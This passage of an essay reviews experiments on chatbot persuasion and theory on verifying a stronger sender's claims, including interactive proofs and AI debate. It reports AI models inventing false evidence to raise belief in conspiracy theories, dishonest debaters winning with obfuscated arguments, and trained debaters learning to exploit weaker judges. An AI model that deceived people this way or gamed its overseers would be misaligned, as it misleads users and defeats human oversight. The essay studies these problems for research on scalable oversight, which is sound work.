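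In the last conversation, the chatbot always argued against the student's answer, on a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded the student 76 percent of the time when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Being right did help in the students' first conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of. There the chatbot persuaded 84 percent when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. People who know something about a question can use that knowledge to test an argument. This fits the results for conspiracy theories, where the researchers had picked people who were unsure, and a chatbot allowed to make things up was about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them.

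Jones and colleagues also varied the chatbot's accuracy in the first four conversations, making it always right, right half the time or always wrong. On two-option questions, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since a listener who notices can choose the other option.

| Adviser's record over four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, if told the right answer after each conversation | Persuaded in the fifth, if never told |
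|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the students treated an adviser who had always been wrong the same as one who had always been right. They rated the unreliable adviser as wrong somewhat more often but didn't act on this, much like the receivers who could describe who sends long reports but still guessed too high. Jain and Perchet's listener also couldn't have kept his record without feedback.

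Even feedback protects people only partly. In a further experiment, the chatbot ended by arguing for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. After four correct pieces of advice, it persuaded 67 percent of the students to change their answer. After four wrong ones, it still persuaded 21 percent. A sender with a good record can sacrifice it to persuade people of the one claim it most wants them to believe.

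These chatbots could lie, so the experiments are better evidence about the listeners than about truthful persuasion. They show that a general warning isn't enough to make people wary. The instructions warned every student that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically.

### Do better models persuade better?

Early evidence suggested that making models larger would do little to make them more persuasive. According to Bocconi University's account of an experiment from March 2025, 24 models each wrote 200-word messages on American policy issues for nearly 26,000 people. An AI message moved opinions by 5.8 points on average, about as much as one written by a person. Models that could write a clear and relevant message all did about equally well, and the researchers estimated that models ten times as large would add less than one point.

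Conversation leaves more room for improvement. In the 2025 experiments on 707 issues, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The later stages of training, which shape how a model answers, mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in those stages were 3.5 points apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues also built a system close to the sender who searches for the most persuasive selection of facts. At every turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. It also raised the share of inaccurate claims by about two percentage points. The drafts were not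 restricted to true statements, so the experiment doesn't show how much the search would help a truthful sender.

The International AI Safety Report (2026), published in February, concluded that AI systems persuade as well as or better than people who are not experts, and can match experts at writing fixed messages. In one study it cites, talking to an AI system shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points, compared with 9 for talking to a person. In the contest with debaters and canvassers four months later, AI systems also persuaded better than experts in conversation. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to a chatbot raised donations by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by under 7 pence.

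Costello's fourth study is the nearest thing to a test of newer models on the same task. Each was free to invent evidence.

| Model | Belief change when it argued for / against the theory | Clearly false claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o (second study) | +11.9 / −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 / −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 / −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 / −25.3 | 88.6% |

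The three newer models moved beliefs further than GPT-4o had, in both directions. The one of these that made the fewest false claims raised belief in the theories most. Some of the increase over GPT-4o may come from differences between the studies, because participants in the fourth study were about 11 years younger on average and their conversations lasted nearly twice as long. A fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where it was told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were clearly false.

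Hearing the case for a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it much more than their willingness to post in its favour online. The share willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points with every model, whereas it fell by 24 points after participants heard the case against the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they publicly endorse, although the posts in the study were mock ones.

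If chatbots persuade mainly through the number of facts they present, they can't gain much more advantage over listeners by adding facts. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation in a median of 9.6 minutes, already more than most people read in that time. Further gains would have to come from choosing better facts, which extra computing power could help a sender do. The only measurement of a chatbot instructed to be truthful used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

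### An experiment on arguments beyond calculation

A patient person with a library could have checked every argument in these experiments. None depended on facts like the bank's list of loans, whose consequences the listener had no means of working out. The listeners were paid volunteers with no particular reason to expect an opponent. The political questions also have no agreed right answer, so nobody can compare the listeners' confidence with the belief limit.

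The mortgage example could supply a better test. A program would generate lists of invented loans sorted into pools, filling the pools at random in 25 of every 100 lists and packing the bad loans into a few pools in the other 75. Each participant would get one complete list, the base rate of 25 percent, and a calculator that works out how often a randomly filled pool would fail. They would then talk to a chatbot told to persuade them that the pools were filled at random. The chatbot could send only statements that the program confirmed as true. Finally, participants would estimate the probability that their list's pools were filled at random, and would earn more for more accurate estimates.

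For every list, honest or rigged, the chatbot could truthfully report the calculator's reassuring answer for randomly filled pools. It could also offer to compare pools for unusual overlaps, and if it knew where the bad loans were, it could steer every comparison towards the clean pools. Telling it where they were would replace the computing power needed to find them. Half of the participants would talk to a chatbot without this information, which would sometimes come across the packed pools by accident. The difference between the two groups would measure how much the chatbot's extra knowledge adds to the persuasive effect of its fluency and the volume of its claims.

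The length of the list would set the difficulty. A participant could find the packing by eye in a short list with a heavy cluster, but would need the researchers' software to find it in a longer one. In the longest lists, the software would fail too. This wouldn't rely on any unproved assumption about hard problems, since it depends only on what the participant can do with his tools in the time he has.

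A calibrated listener can reach 75 percent confidence in an honest list at most one time in three, because 0.25/0.75 is one third. A face-value listener who trusts the calculator would reach that confidence nearly every time. With about 400 participants per condition, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rate of 40 percent against the limit of 33 percent.

The experiment would also vary how wary participants are. One group would hear nothing about the chatbot's aims. A second would learn that the chatbot has been instructed to get them to say yes, that it may have been told where the bad loans are, and that it can make the same reassuring statements about a rigged list. A third would first play 30 rounds and see the truth after each, as in the game with secret numbers, then judge new lists without feedback. Since the loans are invented, no participant would leave with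 a false belief about the world.

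## Making a stronger sender prove its claims

Someone judging a list of loans with a chatbot's help can weigh what the chatbot tells him or set it tests. Tests are useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, as with the two prime factors of a published number. Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to test because they may have no short proof. A wary listener would especially want to test one such claim, that the chatbot had no better report to give.

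### Questions the sender cannot predict

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied proofs that take the form of a conversation. A sender with unlimited computing power, called the prover, answers questions from a listener, called the verifier, who can toss coins but can do only feasible computation. The conversation is an interactive proof if an honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim, and no strategy gives a prover more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

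Suppose the listener has two guest lists that use numbers instead of names, and the sender claims that their patterns of quarrels differ, meaning that no renumbering of the guests turns one list into the other. Nobody knows a short proof that always works for such claims. But the listener can toss a coin to pick one of the lists, renumber its guests at random, show the sender the result and ask which list it came from. If the patterns differ, a sender with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered list could equally have come from either, so she has to guess unless she can see the coin. If the listener repeats the test 20 times, her chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million.

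### Checking a total without adding it up

In 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a much more general method, called sum-check, which lets a listener verify a total he lacks the computing power to add up himself.

Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four possible values of x × y are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so their sum is 1, but the sender claims that the sum is 0. Both parties do their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so −39 and 62 count as the same number.

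1. The listener asks for the total over y alone, as a formula in x. The true answer is x × 0 + x × 1, or just x. It gives 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, which would expose the lie, so the sender answers 1 − 2x instead. This gives 1 and −1, which add up to the 0 she claimed.
2. The listener picks a random value for x from 0 to 100, say 20. The sender's formula gives 1 − 40 = −39, or 62. She has now committed herself to the claim that the total over y is 62 when x is 20. The true total is 20.
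3. The listener asks for the product as a formula in y, with x fixed at 20. The true answer is 20y, but 0 and 20 don't add up to 62, so the sender answers 62y.
4. The listener picks a random value for y, say 7. The sender's formula gives 434, or 30. He works out 20 × 7 for himself and gets 140, or 39. The numbers differ, so he rejects the claim.

The listener accepts only formulas whose graphs are straight lines, since the true ones are. Two different lines agree on at most one of the 101 possible values. The sender's 1 − 2x agrees with the true formula, x, only at 34. If the listener picks 34, which has one chance in 101, her claim becomes true and she can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise she has at most one more chance in 101 of this happening, when he picks y. Whatever formulas she chooses, she fools him with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. He can make this probability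 as small as he likes by using a larger prime.

The same method can show that no seating plan keeps all enemies apart. Each quarrel gets a formula in the two guests' table numbers that equals 1 if they sit apart and 0 if they sit together. The product of these formulas is 1 for a plan that works and 0 for any other, so its total over all possible plans is the number of plans that work. Showing that no plan works therefore means showing that this total is 0.

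With 100 guests and three tables, the listener needs a prime of about 48 digits, large enough that a nonzero total can't be mistaken for 0. He asks one question per guest, then evaluates the product once, multiplying at most 4,950 numbers. The chance that he accepts a false claim is below one in 10⁴³. The sender, using the obvious method, has to add up about 5 × 10⁴⁷ terms.

In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers can have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a feasible amount of memory. A listener with a modest computer can therefore verify any answer that a much more powerful sender could compute within that much memory, including the answer that no solution exists.

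### What the sender can and cannot prove this way

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as one sum over the possible states divided by another. If 40 yes-or-no variables describe the state, a listener can ask a sender with a large computer for both sums and check each in 40 rounds. The sender does about a trillion additions, and the listener does only a little arithmetic. He can thus get the correct posterior even from a sender who would prefer to mislead him.

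To do this, the listener needs formulas for the prior and the sender's reporting rule that he can evaluate for any values he picks. If her rule is to give the most persuasive report available, he also needs to know, for each state, whether she could have given a more persuasive one. That makes the calculation harder, but it still needs only a feasible amount of memory, so Shamir's theorem still applies. In principle, a listener who knows the list of possible findings can get a strong sender to prove what her omissions imply.

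The claim has to be formal. The investigator in the burglary example could prove that, given the three findings on the list, no other report would have served her better. She can't prove in this way that she looked for a beard or that the list is complete. A proof also wouldn't help the television producer who doesn't know how pretenders behave.

The sender also needs enormous computing power, even when she is honest. The bank that cannot easily show that its pools are clean could prove it interactively if it could do the necessary calculation, but knowing which of its loans are bad doesn't make it able to. So the listener gains most in a middle range, where the calculation is too big for him but not for her. A problem with a trillion states falls in that range, but seating 100 guests is too big a problem for the sender too.

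### When a person does the checking

A computer carries out sum-check without mistakes, but a person may make them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what a person can rely on when the prover is a language model and either can make mistakes. The person checks one detail at a time, rejects the claim at the first failure, and accepts it after enough passes. Only a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim counts as evidence. Asking the model to explain itself does not count, though it may suggest what to check next.

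Their example is a conference organiser whose AI system claims that a schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, checking a requirement at random exposes the problem one time in 50. To keep the chance of accepting such a schedule below 5 percent, the organiser would need 149 random checks in a row to pass, so she would do better to check all 50 requirements once.

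Random checks are more useful when a single error affects nearly every possible question, as it does in sum-check. Zhang and colleagues use a test for matrix multiplication, devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, that has this property to a lesser degree. To check a claimed product of two 100-by-100 tables of numbers, the listener picks a random column of zeros and ones and multiplies it by the claimed product and, separately, by the two original tables in turn. If the product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Five such tests take about 150,000 multiplications, compared with a million to redo the calculation by the ordinary method, and a wrong product passes all five at most one time in 32.

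More checks protect the listener from false claims but give true ones more chances to fail. If the person slips in one check out of 100, and any slip makes a true claim fail, a true claim passes five checks 95 percent of the time but 149 checks only 22 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues have tested their protocol with language models but not yet with people. They had one model question another about its answers to two sets of very hard exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the answering model to defend wrong answers, the questioner rejected most of them.

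### A certificate that the sender kept her promise

An interactive proof can show that a calculation is right. A listener may also want proof that the sender followed the rule she announced. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she follows it. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Azar (2026) asks how she could bind herself to the rule in practice.

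Azar's main application is a regulator that tests banks and tells depositors the results. Revealing everything could set off a run on a weak bank, while revealing nothing would put no pressure on weak banks to improve, so the best rule may be partly random. Using the numbers from the prosecutor example, suppose that 30 banks in 100 are strong and that depositors keep their money in a bank if it is at least 50 percent likely to be strong. The regulator announces that it will pass every strong bank and pass each weak bank with probability 3/7. About 60 banks then pass, half of them strong.

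Now suppose that each result comes with a certificate proving that the announced rule produced it. The regulator can still cheat if it sees the results first. It can withhold a fail and, if nobody counts the draws, draw again until the bank passes. All 100 banks then have a pass with a valid certificate, and depositors who trust the certificates believe each bank has a 50 percent chance of being strong, when the true chance is 30 percent. The belief limit fails even though every disclosure is true, because the regulator chose which draws to disclose.

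Azar's remedy is to keep the sender from learning anything about the result. In his receiver-private certified persuasion, a procedure takes the true state, draws a result by the announced rule and gives it to the listener with a certificate. In a version that allows the sender to refuse, everyone sees the refusal. She decides after she learns the state but before the draw, so she can refuse because a bank is weak, but not because the draw came out badly.

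No trusted person needs to run the procedure. Azar proves that building it is equivalent to a well-known cryptographic task, secure two-party computation, in which two parties calculate something together without showing each other their inputs. The proof uses a simpler task, random oblivious transfer, as an intermediate step. In this task, a sender holds two random messages, and the listener receives one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The listener learns nothing about the other message, and the sender doesn't learn which one the listener received.

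Certified persuasion provides oblivious transfer directly when the state is the pair of messages and the announced rule is to reveal one of them at random. Conversely, cryptographers showed in the 1980s that parties with oblivious transfer can carry out any feasible joint computation privately, and drawing a stress-test result is such a computation.

Here the listener depends on computationally hard problems, which have mostly worked against him so far. The regulator's computers help produce the encrypted result, and a regulator with unlimited computing power could decrypt it and go back to selecting among the draws. Some versions of oblivious transfer rely on the difficulty of factoring, and others on problems that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers.

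The certificate relies on auditors and supervisors to check the bank's accounts, so a bank that deceives them can still get a properly certified pass. Depositors also have to interpret a refusal to take part. Even when everything works, 60 banks pass, the most the belief limit allows. The certificate stops the regulator from exceeding that limit but does not make it reveal more. Azar describes the findings as preliminary and sketches how existing tools could support such a system, but has not built one.

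### Two rivals before a weaker judge

A listener can also have two strong senders argue against each other. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, picks the winner.

The hope is that the debaters will narrow a huge question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to some software. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a single call to a library, and they end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that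 up without understanding the rest of the code.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a simple version of debate in which one debater writes out every step of its reasoning in a form that a person could check. The opponent points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater is proven to win with little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, however much its opponent has. But the argument may be far too long to write out. Debaters would then have to state only the main steps and expand whichever one the opponent disputes, which gives a dishonest debater a chance to win.

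Beth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported the problem in 2020, after running debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument for a false answer in which both sides knew there was a mistake but neither could find it. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. It does, and the honest debater can show this with a fast test that recognises a composite number without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues as follows:

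1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two statements is false. (Both are false if X separates the two primes, but the dishonest debater can avoid this by looking only for the smaller prime.) To know which one is false, the honest debater would need to know which side of X the prime is on. If it could always tell, it could find the prime by repeated halving, and so factor the number in about a thousand steps. Since it can't, it can only pick a statement at random. The dishonest debater then splits the range for that statement in two and repeats the process.

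After ten such splits there are 1,024 ranges, and the smaller prime lies in one of them. A judge who checks a single range at random finds nothing wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024. An honest debater with a long argument would look much the same to the judge, because its opponent could also say there must be a mistake somewhere.

The dishonest debater is a borderline case of truthfulness. One of these 1,024 statements is false, but the debater doesn't know which one and can sincerely give each a 99.9 percent chance of being true. It is like telling every ticket holder in a lottery that their ticket will lose. A fact-checker who scored the statements one at a time, as the one in Costello and colleagues' experiments did, would find them almost perfectly accurate. A rule against asserting what the sender believes to be false doesn't catch this either, because the debater believes each statement,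 even though it knows that one of them is false.

A debater can also defend a false claim F without factoring, by choosing a statement A that everyone considers about as likely to be true as false and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, and finding out which requires determining whether A is true. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues considered the factoring example easy to spot, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could not find a feature that separated the obfuscated arguments from the honest ones.

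*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the opponent pose related problems whose answers it secretly knows. With RSA-2048, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask the debater which range contains the smaller one. A debater who can't answer has no basis for its claims about the original number. This works only for some kinds of problem.

### Making the prover find the mistake

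Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published another approach, prover-estimator debate, in June 2025. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each claim is true, and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until the judge can settle a claim directly.

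Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong. In the last round, the judge's verdict determines the error. In earlier rounds, Alice earns points if Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit the probabilities he gives for its parts.

In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob says that each of Alice's two statements has a 50 percent chance of being true and that exactly one of them is. This fits his view that her conclusion is false. To gain anything, Alice has to pick a statement and say whether 50 percent is too high or too low. She doesn't know which it is, so on average she gains nothing. Because she can't win without finding a flaw in his probabilities, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument, as he would in ordinary debate.

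The general proof uses computational indistinguishability, which also hides the bank's cluster of bad loans. Here, Alice cannot tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, on average over the questions. To construct such probabilities, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever some test available to Alice can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. They prove that this process ends after a limited number of steps. But each step requires the true answers, so the proof shows that a good Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him.

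The theorem needs two conditions for an honest Alice to win:

- **She can answer her own questions.** Alice must know the right answer to every smaller claim that could come up.
- **Her argument is stable.** If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

Let d be the depth of the debate, the number of times Alice breaks a claim down. If both conditions hold for nearly every question, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average for nearly every question, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. Whether or not the conditions hold, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. So when the conditions do hold, if Alice chooses the strategy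 that does best against Bob's best response, she answers nearly every question correctly.

The theorem's requirements can be strict even for short debates. With ρ = 2 and d = 10, the reward for honesty is 1/2,048. To guarantee that Alice answers at least 95 percent of questions correctly, each of the two conditions can fail on at most about five questions in a million. The computing power Bob needs, relative to Alice's, includes a factor of about 40 billion and grows exponentially with the number of parts into which she breaks each claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but they mean how it grows, not how much he needs for a debate of a particular size.

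### Honest arguments that lose

The stability condition rules out some sound arguments. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary, as is common in mathematical proofs. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which, so each step has a 99 percent chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice can get very little reward for correcting him. His answers are exactly the ones he should give if the argument were obfuscated.

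Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence are more stable. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so small doubts about each study weaken the argument only a little, and ρ is 4. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, and her others can be unstable. If she has none, the protocol rejects the answer, even when both debaters know it is true. This preserves the guarantee against dishonest provers.

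In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but objected that it didn't solve the problem she had raised, which was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. The objection seems right for claims that rest on long chains of reasoning. How much it matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and nobody has measured that. Irving replied that he saw this as an empirical question and hoped for more experiments with human judges.

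The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who then joined the project found and corrected the error, and the 2026 version contains their proof.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system tries to convince the judge of an answer. Debate did better than consultancy in earlier studies where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, the advantage was smaller or absent.

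*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied that harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One AI system proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of the same system acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The score averages how well the judge recognised right answers and how well it recognised wrong ones.

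| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
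| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Where debate helped, the main effect was that judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic could point to an input on which the program failed or an example that the proposed rule didn't fit, and anyone can check such short proofs. Proving that a program has no bugs is hard, but a critic who finds one can easily refute the claim.

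In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once it had a critic to summarise. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique achieved nearly all of the gain.

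In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and with AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in turns of at most 100 words, and the judges picked one statement before reading the debate and again afterward. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

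| Judges | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People in groups, voting with weights after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate improved people's judgment, but a coin toss would get half of these questions right. The percentages for single judges fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and coin tosses would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. People seem to have dropped a mistaken starting belief more than they learned the answer. Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but the improvement there, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, could easily be chance, as could the fall for Claude Sonnet 4.

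The consultants may have persuaded people despite the consultancy result. Each argued for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others, so persuasion in the two directions would cancel out, as it nearly did among the people who discussed conspiracy theories with a chatbot.

Debate may help less as the gap in skill between debaters and judge widens. A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others, which Elasky and colleagues cite, examined four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap, overseers did best in the debate game, but their success rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

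The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of training. In one, debate with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced the tendency of AI systems to find loopholes in their tasks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate itself. Some models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, and others ended up in exchanges that gave the judge no information, rather than settling into the honest behaviour that the theory predicts at equilibrium. The theorem guarantees that honesty is rewarded when Bob responds as well as he can, but ordinary training did not get Bob to do that in these experiments.
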